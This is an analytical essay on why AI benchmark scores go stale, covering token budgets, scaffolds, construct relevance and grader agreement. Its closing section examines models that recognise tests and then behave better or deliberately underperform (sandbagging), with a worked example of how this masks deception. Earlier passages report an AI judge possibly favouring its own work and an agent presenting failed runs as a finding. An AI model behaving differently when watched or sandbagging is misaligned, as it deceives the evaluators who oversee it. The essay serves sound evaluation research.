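For Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, the two scores mentioned earlier give a gap of 55.4 − 45.9 = 9.5 points. The gap is a lower bound on what elicitation could add, because it uses the best score anyone has found so far. For a given model and standard protocol, it can only grow as people find better methods. If every model had the same gap, all the scores would be too low but the ranking would be right, whereas differing gaps make the ranking depend on the protocol.

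Measuring the gap requires somebody to have tried a better protocol. A different measure, the slope at the budget limit, needs only the records of runs that the evaluator has already made. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define it by comparing the score y at the token limit with the score at half the limit:

slope = [ y(limit) − y(limit / 2) ] / log₁₀ 2

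The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model has solved 40% of the tasks by 5 million tokens and 46% by 10 million, where the evaluator stops. The slope is 6 / log10(2), or about 20 points per tenfold increase. The 46% score is a lower bound, because it was still rising steeply when the evaluator stopped.

McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when the slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase. A slope of 1 amounts to a gain of only 0.3 points between half the limit and the full limit. Most of their curves rest on about 500 runs, so two late successes are enough to push a curve over the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, a single late success produces a slope of 5.5. The threshold is useful for describing curves, but it is too sensitive to chance to prove that one is still rising.

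### What larger token budgets revealed

Most of the researchers behind the study work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The main experiment tested six models, three generations each of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (5, 5.2 and 5.4). The models worked on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, including HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a language model grades against doctors' criteria. The study also used existing AISI results on two cyberattack benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

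All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, in which the model acts, sees the outcome and acts again. The token budgets were roughly 10 to 1,000 times common defaults. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if a second language model judged that the first was repeating itself.

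Each model tried each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In both conditions, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets that other evaluators typically use. Where those budgets vary, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the range. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

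| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points, with spread | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
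| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the average gains, so the averages are poor predictors of how much any one model will benefit. The FrontierMath figure is especially unreliable because it comes from only 12 public problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half problems. Newer models may also have trained on some of these problems.

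The gain listed for Terminal-Bench is small mainly because its budget rose by a factor of only 1.4. Per tenfold increase in budget, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Starting from the top of the typical range also leaves out gains at lower budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator using a budget near the bottom of the range may therefore substantially underestimate a model's capability.

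Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depends on telling the model whether its answers are right. The larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A programmer can often provide such feedback by running tests, but someone who asks an expert question because they do not know the answer cannot, so the higher figure does not apply to them.

The cyberattack results are the clearest case of token budgets that were once adequate and no longer are. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security firm Irregular, explains that older models tended to lose track or get stuck early, so extra tokens mostly added cost. From November 2025, new models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

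AISI writes that newer models turn extra computing effort into larger gains than older ones. This pattern is well supported for cyberattacks, plausible for mathematics and command-line work, and not visible elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether newer models' curves rise more steeply once the models start solving tasks. The rank correlation between steepness and release date, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one, was 0.94 on the 71 smaller cyberattack tasks, 0.60 on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks. With only six models, even 0.60 could be due to chance.

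### What a flat curve leaves open

A flat curve shows that more tokens of the same kind did not help, but the model may still be able to do better. On HealthBench, every model's curve levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Yet when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it on one long attempt, the success rate, with success defined as an answer above the median score, rose from 50% to 78%. The 78% is based on the best of the ten attempts, so only a user who can recognise a good answer would get the full benefit.

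Similarly, on SWE-bench Pro, tokens beyond the usual budget added only 0.3 points, while letting the model submit more than one answer added 14.4. Nearly all of that gain came within the first three or four submissions, well before most runs reached the limit. An evaluator who allowed only one submission would have seen a flat and much lower curve.

Many runs also ended before using all their allotted tokens. In the condition without feedback, 92% of the runs on SWE-bench Pro and all of those on HealthBench stopped because the model was repeating itself. It may have been repeating a correct answer, or it may have failed to find a new approach, in which case a different scaffold might have helped. Some SWE-bench Pro tasks may also be faulty, which would keep the curve flat however good the model is.

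The level of the curve helps explain why a model stopped improving, which the slope alone cannot show. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both stopped improving within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos levelled off after completing most of the steps.

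### How the budget changes the measured pace of progress

A fixed token limit affects long tasks first. For each of 289 tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human needs. The number of tokens grew roughly as the human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

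A low token limit holds back the models that can handle long tasks, which are usually the newest. AISI estimated time horizons for cyberattack tasks at an 80% success rate, and found that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from about two hours to 14. The trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million.

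A larger budget can change the growth rate if it helps newer models more than older ones. At 67 to 91 days per doubling, the horizon doubles roughly four to five and a half times a year, and a sevenfold increase adds another 2.8 doublings. If the larger budget multiplied the newest models' horizon by seven and left that of year-old models unchanged, the year's growth would be roughly 50 to 70% faster. The older models also gained something, so the effect would be smaller.

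The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May 2026, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI had since added longer tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that month, describes horizons as impossible to calculate without the 2.5-million-token limit, because the best models succeed at nearly every task. The later estimates rely on a statistical method that keeps the fitted curve from becoming extreme.

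The estimated doubling time depends as much on the period measured as on the token budget. In February, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. That is about 143 days, roughly twice the 67 to 91 days for the past year's models. Changing the tasks and software had a smaller effect at METR, which reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the two figures rest on somewhat different sets of models. Any estimate of how fast evaluations become obsolete will also depend on such choices.

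AISI knows that the 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do, but keeps it so that results remain comparable over time. The protocol is obsolete for estimating what a well-funded attacker could achieve but still useful for comparing generations of models. The limit also makes the items look further from saturation than they are. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six without it. With better elicitation, the suite could no longer separate the best models, so AISI would have to replace the items as well as the protocol.

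### Comparing scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the budget. Starace compared three scaffolds on five models with their reasoning modes switched off. The first was a simple loop of acting and observing, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out.

The 28-point difference mentioned earlier was for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% on the harder questions with the simple loop and 84% with the three roles. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's servers. If those runs are counted as wrong answers, the model's largest difference between scaffolds was 14 points. GPT-5.5's largest difference was only 6 points.

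Differences of this kind can reverse a ranking. On the harder questions, Starace's figures imply that GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 7 points with the simple loop (76% to 69%) and trailed it by about 4 with the plan-first scaffold (82% to 86%). There were only 86 such questions, so either lead could be due to chance. The simple loop also had different tools, including a full web browser instead of a search tool, and these may explain part of the change.

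Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest model depended on its scaffold the most. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the elicitation gap will close as models improve.

Specialised scaffolds do not always help, either. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Anthropic's Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex seemed to outperform METR's default scaffolds in measurements of the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Yet Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 its 9.5-point advantage on SWE-bench Pro. The size of an elicitation gap depends on the model, the tasks and the standard scaffold, and a good standard scaffold leaves less to gain.

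The measure also assumes that one end of the scale is the model's best performance, which is true of abilities but not of tendencies. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers by six models on four safety benchmarks. Averaged over all models, two of the three scaffolds changed scores by less than a point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate workers, lowered them by 7.3 points. This scaffold often dropped the answer options, and switching the same questions from multiple choice to free text was alone enough to change scores by about 5 to 20 points.

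The averages hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. No protocol measures a model's "true" sycophancy, so evaluators have to test the model in the configuration people will use.

### How published studies test models

Stale results are common in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the test took place, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, which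 is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an index value, the median gap was 3.52 points. This suggests that the usual delay is longer than 180 days and that the headline figure is too high. However, papers that give a date may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, medical papers give one far more often than programming papers do.

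Most papers also don't report the protocol. Of 524 papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, only 21.2% said whether it was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A reader who reads that "AI" failed at a diagnosis often cannot tell which settings were used, and so cannot repeat the test with better ones.

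None of this shows that the conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and they stress that a conclusion can be true even if the models tested were far behind the frontier. Better models and better elicitation could overturn only the negative findings. If weak models were the main cause of those findings, we would expect papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but the audit found no significant difference.

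### Matching the budget to the actor

No evaluation can logically prove that a model lacks an ability, because any failure might turn into a success under better conditions. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, concede much of this in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They call a model's absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target" and suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time.

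An evaluator can test a claim that specifies the attacker's budget, time and methods, such as "An attacker with $10,000 and the scaffolds known today could not do this within a month." The claim may be false, but its truth does not depend on methods that have not been invented yet. Such claims also suit most safety evaluations, since a regulator usually has some kind of attacker in mind.

Matching an attacker's resources is hard because the evaluator has to match total spending on the task, not just the tokens per run. AISI's cyberattack runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so $10,000 would buy a thousand of them. If a model succeeds in 0.5% of runs, an attacker who makes a thousand runs has a chance of over 99% of at least one success, while an evaluator who makes five has a 2.5% chance of seeing one. Five runs without a success are consistent with a success rate as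 high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. The evaluator could instead extrapolate from cheaper tests, but AISI lists the reliability of such extrapolation as an open question.

Reporting a curve makes extrapolation easier and takes little extra work. If the evaluator records how many tokens each successful run used before succeeding, one set of runs at the highest budget also gives the score at every lower budget, assuming the model would have worked the same way under a lower limit. Readers can then look up the score at the budget available to the actor they are concerned about. At present they often cannot even find the limit that was used. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report scores on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 did not state a token budget.

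The evaluator still has to decide where the curve should end. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that more tokens no longer let the model solve new tasks. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, and it rises again when the budget lets failing runs go on too long. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a company that pays for routine work, but an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to spend far more.

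A curve measured with one scaffold does not show what the model could do with another. An attacker's budget is also a poor measure of whether they have access to a good scaffold because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it. A claim about what an attacker can do should therefore name the scaffolds the evaluator tried and the date of the test.

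The date also matters because token prices change. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the same attacker could afford ten times as many. On the curve with a slope of 20 points per tenfold increase, the score would rise from 46% to about 66% with no change in the model, provided the curve kept rising at the same rate. With a slope of 1 point, the score would rise by only about 1 point. The slope at the limit is therefore a rough guide to how soon to rerun the test.

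## Loss of construct relevance: when the score stops tracking what matters

People may not learn what they need to know from a score, even if it comes from the best known protocol and questions no model has seen, and is well below the ceiling. Either the score has stopped reflecting the ability it used to measure (the construct), or it still reflects that ability but the ability no longer matters for the score's intended use. New items or a new scoring rule can often fix the first problem, but not the second.

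### Broken links and unimportant constructs

Single-fact retrieval tests an ability that has become less important. The evaluator hides one sentence in a very long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The test made sense when models first accepted long texts, because nobody knew whether they could use all of the text. People then began to give models work that combines many facts, such as checking a year's invoices against the contracts behind them. San Joaquin and colleagues list this among their cases of invalidated assumptions. The test still measures the same ability, but a good result no longer shows that the model is fit for the work.

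A model that finds any one fact 90% of the time will find all ten facts a task needs in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of cases, if the misses are independent. It must then also compare those facts, which a single-fact test does not measure. The test can still rule a model out, since one that misses half of all single facts will almost always fail at combining ten, but it can no longer show that a model is good enough.

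An ability can become unimportant while scores on tests of it are still far from the ceiling. Suppose the best models score between 30% and 70% on a test of multiplying eight-digit numbers without tools. The test ranks them reliably and leaves plenty of room for better ones. But the ranking is useless to a company whose models can all do the multiplication by running code. A researcher who studies how models calculate internally might still want it.

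A loss of construct relevance can be just as hard to see in the scores. Suppose an evaluator uses a language model to judge pairs of essays written by other models, and at first its verdicts agree with those of human readers. Developers then train their models against similar judges, and the new models learn what such judges reward, perhaps length or a confident tone. The judge now agrees with readers less often. But if the competing models are closely matched, each still wins about half its comparisons, so the results don't reveal the problem.

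Something like this may be happening with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. His description is a commentator's impression rather than a measured result.

Bean and colleagues describe a slower process that can happen without an AI judge. When many researchers use the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that raise its score, and their methods gradually become fitted to that benchmark. Bean and colleagues count this as a form of contamination. As with training on look-alike tasks, fresh questions of the same type may not restore the link between the score and what it is meant to measure.

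### From the items to the outcome

A user who draws a practical conclusion from a score must assume that the items represent the domain they come from, that the score reflects ability in that domain, and that this ability predicts what happens when the system is used.

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, illustrates all three. A user who relies on it to choose a mathematics tutor has to assume that its word problems are typical of school mathematics, that a correct final number shows the model can reason through such problems, and that a model with this ability will help pupils. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but they point out that the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer need not be a failure of reasoning. They also ask for more clarity when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical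 reasoning".

| Step | Example of how it can fail | Type of loss | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items represent the domain | Programmers now use models on whole projects, but the items are still single functions | Broken link | New items |
| The score reflects the ability | New models have learned to please the AI judge | Broken link | New scoring rule or human judges |
| The ability predicts outcomes in use | The test forbids tools, but the models in use can run code | Unimportant construct | A different evaluation |

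Which step has failed can depend on how the evaluator defined the construct. If HumanEval is a test of "programming", its items no longer represent what programmers ask of models. An evaluator who defined the construct as "writing short functions" would find the items as representative as ever and would place the failure in the last step.

Many evaluators leave that definition vague. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels: a broad background concept, a precise ("systematized") version of it, the measuring instrument, and the individual measurements. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) uses the same levels and describes validity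 problems as slippage between them. For example, a stereotyping benchmark might ask crowd workers to label a model's output as stereotyping or not. Without a precise concept, the labels may miss part of what the developers meant, and a later reader cannot tell whether the benchmark has drifted from its construct, because the developers never wrote down a definition.

A weak step also limits what the others can achieve. In the simplest statistical model, the score is related to the outcome only through the ability, and the correlations multiply:

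r(score, outcome) = r(score, ability) × r(ability, outcome)

If the two correlations on the right are 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation between the score and the outcome is 0.72. Halving either one lowers it to 0.36. A user who sees only the fall from 0.72 to 0.36 can tell that the score now predicts the outcome less well, but not whether to repair the test or replace it.

### How well benchmarks support each step at release

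Loss of relevance is easiest to detect if someone first established that relevance. Bean and colleagues' review shows how often benchmark developers do so. The review started with 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024, of which 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts then selected and coded the final 445.

Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. To choose test items, 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data, and 17.1% drew at least some items at random from a defined set. In scoring, 81.3% used exact matching with a reference answer and 13% used human ratings. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

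These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the most widely used ones.

The review describes benchmarks at publication, so it cannot show how many have lost relevance since. That number is probably hard to find if about two thirds of articles never compared the benchmark with a realistic setting. Without an early comparison, an evaluator who finds a weak relationship between the two today cannot tell whether it was ever stronger.

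### Checking the score against an outside criterion

The most direct measure of relevance is the correlation between benchmark scores and an outside criterion, such as the share of a model's work that a client accepts. To detect a loss of relevance, evaluators have to re-estimate this correlation for each generation of models. A correlation of 0.8 among 2024 models is weak evidence of the correlation among 2026 models, which developers may have trained differently.

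Each generation contains few models, so estimates of the correlation are imprecise. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. If the correlation were 0.5 for the next ten models, the drop could easily be due to chance.

The correlation can also stay high because better models tend to be better at almost everything, even if the score doesn't measure the construct. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, whom *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites, proposed a single general intelligence to explain similar correlations in people. Suppose scores on chess puzzles and success at drafting contracts each correlate with general ability at 0.9 and are otherwise unrelated. They will then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though chess skill contributes nothing to drafting.

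An evaluator can allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates what is left after removing the influence of general ability. With x for the benchmark score, y for the criterion and g for general ability, it is

r(x, y | g) = [ r(x, y) − r(x, g) r(y, g) ] / √( [1 − r(x, g)²] [1 − r(y, g)²] )

If the observed correlation between chess and drafting were 0.85, the partial correlation would be (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19 ≈ 0.21. In practice, g has to come from an index of many benchmarks that excludes the one under study.

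Whether general ability is a problem depends on how the score is used. A buyer who only wants to pick the better model can use the chess puzzles as long as the correlation lasts. A developer who wants better contracts from a model will not get them by improving its chess, and once developers train for chess, buyers will no longer be able to use the puzzles to choose a model.

A correlation can also fall although the link is intact. Suppose that scores and the criterion both have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models and correlate at 0.9. A 10-point higher score then goes with a 9-point better outcome on average, with a scatter of about 8.7 points around that line. Now take only the leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The line predicts differences of about 4.5 points between them, which the same scatter largely hides. Their correlation is

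r = 4.5 / √(4.5² + 8.7²) ≈ 0.46

The correlation is low because the models have become more alike, while the relationship between score and outcome has not changed. An evaluator should therefore report the slope of the line and the scatter around it for each generation, along with the correlation. If slope and scatter are stable, the score still tracks the outcome, and the low correlation means only that the benchmark cannot rank models so close together. A flatter slope or wider scatter is better evidence than a low correlation that the score has stopped tracking the outcome.

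All this assumes that the criterion stays the same. OpenAI has published how often its agents complete tasks that its researchers give them, a criterion very close to real use. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT.com, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

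Such a change can hide progress or be mistaken for it. If the researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, overall success at these rates would be 52%. If they grew more ambitious and delegated four serving tasks for each monitoring task, it would fall to about 36%, even though the agents hadn't changed. Statisticians who measure inflation face the same problem when shoppers change what they buy. One of their solutions, fixing the mix at that of a base period, would work here too.

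### Comparing automatic scores with expert judgement

Outcomes in use can take months to observe. A quicker check is to have experts grade a sample of the automatically scored answers and see how often their grades match the scores. This shows whether the scoring rule still works, but not whether the tasks matter.

An automatic grader's agreement with human experts should be compared with how often the experts agree with each other. On a subset of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, which reports on work by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. A grader that matched the experts in 70% of cases would therefore be about as good as another expert. However, if there were two equally common verdicts, random guessing would match the experts in 50% of cases. Readers can't judge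 whether 70% is good unless the evaluator reports both the experts' agreement rate and the rate expected from guessing.

In a Carnegie Mellon University study, scientists' agreement with an AI judge depended on what it was judging. Inc. Russia reports that ten specialists from US national laboratories prepared 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and nine AI systems each worked on all of them. GPT-6 Astra reviewed each of the 135 resulting papers four times. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research in every case, but with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases.

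Astra was also one of the nine contestants. It came first when the study lowered the required standard to 90%, and it had the most papers without a violation of scientific integrity (11 of 15, against 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in second place). Astra may well have deserved this result, but agreement averaged over all contestants does not rule out a bias towards the judge's own work. The evaluator should report agreement separately for each model and check it again for each new generation of models.

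### Asking experts whether the items still matter

Experts can also review the items without looking at any model's answers. The evaluator describes the use, and several practitioners judge whether each item is a task that people still do, that they would give to a model, and that resembles real work in the information and tools available. The evaluator could then report the share of items that most reviewers accept. If that share falls from 80% to 40% over three years, the benchmark has lost relevance for that use, regardless of how models score on it.

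Reviewing a benchmark's tasks for relevance takes few resources and works before anyone has outcome data. It can't detect a scoring rule that has stopped working, because reviewers see only the tasks. Reviewers may also disagree about what matters. *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, with tasks based on the work of professionals averaging 14 years of experience. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose domains by their share of the economy. They built GDPx, SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, around 11 fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, such as chip design and biology, and left out government and real estate.

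Their choice makes sense for an investor who follows the most capable models, but an estate agent would learn more from a benchmark that includes real estate. A panel that rates items therefore has to know what the benchmark will be used for.

Reviewers also need enough documentation. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews of existing benchmarks, grading one as verified and three as flawed. It could not reach a verdict on four others for lack of information (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

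### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

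The errors were often of a kind that cannot occur in question-and-answer tests. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial experiment on other models, it allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and put too much information into the chart, although it had many examples to follow. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

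The six models in the November round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard, so a top place on the index does not guarantee acceptable work. According to Zvi, in *AI #195*, Astra matches Fable on the index. The employee standard alone cannot show whether they are also equally good at Epoch AI's work, because both fall short of it.

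These results come from one employer with its own tastes. They also don't show that the index has lost relevance, because that would require evidence that it used to predict such work better.

Scores also understate models' progress when an organisation keeps removing tasks that models can do. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a model averages 65% on 11 tasks and scores 100% on a twelfth, removing the twelfth lowers its average from about 68% to 65%.

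Benchmarks made from real work can also disagree with each other. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and that the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that GDPval was close to saturated and the Remote Labor Index was far from it. The Center for AI Safety has since reported that newer models automate substantially more of the freelance projects.

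The difference comes from the tasks. Automatic scoring does not explain it, because people graded both benchmarks. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a GDPval task in which the model must write a quote for a prospective buyer of medical equipment. The model receives the client's request and a price list, and can find the relevant standards on the web. Many of the freelance projects require visual or audio work, at which models were much weaker.

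Burnham considers GDPval sound evidence about self-contained digital work, which is what it tests. Tom Adamczewski recalled on the same podcast that OpenAI had presented it as something like a leading indicator of automation, and he thought it had failed at that. If GDPval scores never supported inferences about automated jobs, the claim was flawed from the start, so this failure is not a case of obsolescence.

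GDPval has probably lost relevance for another use, choosing an agent that must find its own source material. In 2025 many users pasted documents into a chat window and asked for a report, which is much like a GDPval task. SemiAnalysis argues that the benchmark predates modern agents, which can search a company's files. In one GDPx task, the model has to find the facts for a private equity deal in about 2,000 files. The best model passed only 12% of GDPx overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. A GDPval score still measures how well a model writes up material it has been given, but it gives little information about how well the model can find that material, which is the hardest part of this kind of work.

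Lee expects the gap between measurable and useful abilities to grow. Most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals can change along the way. These differences matter far more in a task that takes a month than in one that takes ten minutes. As people give models longer tasks, a benchmark of self-contained tasks can lose relevance even if it doesn't change.

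Productivity claims are especially prone to this problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them. The paper attributes this to the choice of what to measure, so scoring the same tasks more accurately would not fix it.

Naam makes the clearest claim that the gap is already widening, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compares METR's time horizons, and forecasts built on them, with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task a model can complete in real research. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, whereas OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

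These figures come from different models and tasks and rely on different ways of estimating human time, so their ratio does not measure how far off METR's horizons are. A constant proportional error would not make the benchmark obsolete anyway. If real horizons were always a quarter of the measured ones, a user could divide by four. The benchmark becomes misleading if the ratio of real to measured horizons keeps changing unpredictably, which Naam's argument about a growing gap implies.

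OpenAI's results also show rapid progress in real work. Between March and October, success rates rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Testing whether the link between benchmark performance and real work is weakening would require measuring the same models on both METR's tasks and a fixed mix of real tasks at several dates.

Sometimes a test seems to have lost relevance only because people expected too much to follow from a high score. Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have predicted much bigger economic effects from models that scored 50% on GPQA's science questions than actually occurred. Burnham gave the example of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" has to be the trophy. A high score on these schemas once appeared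 on a list of signs that general AI had arrived. Models now solve them easily. The forecast about general AI was wrong, but Burnham still considers the models' success a meaningful sign that computers can handle language flexibly.

### When models recognise that they are being tested

Some evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, for example whether it will deceive a user to reach a goal. They usually use invented scenarios, on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in real ones. But a model that recognises a scenario as a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It could also do worse on purpose in tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

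The effect on the score depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Let q be the share of scenarios that it recognises, b_test the rate of bad behaviour in those, and b_use the rate in scenarios that it takes to be real. The evaluator observes

b_observed = q × b_test + (1 − q) × b_use

Suppose a model deceives users in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of an evaluation's scenarios as tests, the evaluator will observe deception in 8% of the scenarios. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 80%, the figure will be 2%. The drop will look like progress, although the new model will deceive users as often as the old one did. This can happen at any score level.

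Using the same scenarios for both models doesn't make the comparison fair, because the scenarios mostly measure the old model's ordinary behaviour and the new model's behaviour under observation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attempts to make models misbehave, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

Recognising tests distorts the score only if the model can tell them from real use and acts on the difference. If b_test equals b_use, the score is right even if the model recognises every scenario. A model can also suspect a test often without distorting the score, as long as it does so just as often in real use. Evaluators therefore need to measure both recognition and its effect on behaviour. To measure recognition, they can show the model a mixture of test scenarios and real conversations and ask whether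 each is a test, or read its reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks give only a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. To measure the effect, they can run each scenario with and without the details that reveal it as a test and compare the model's behaviour.

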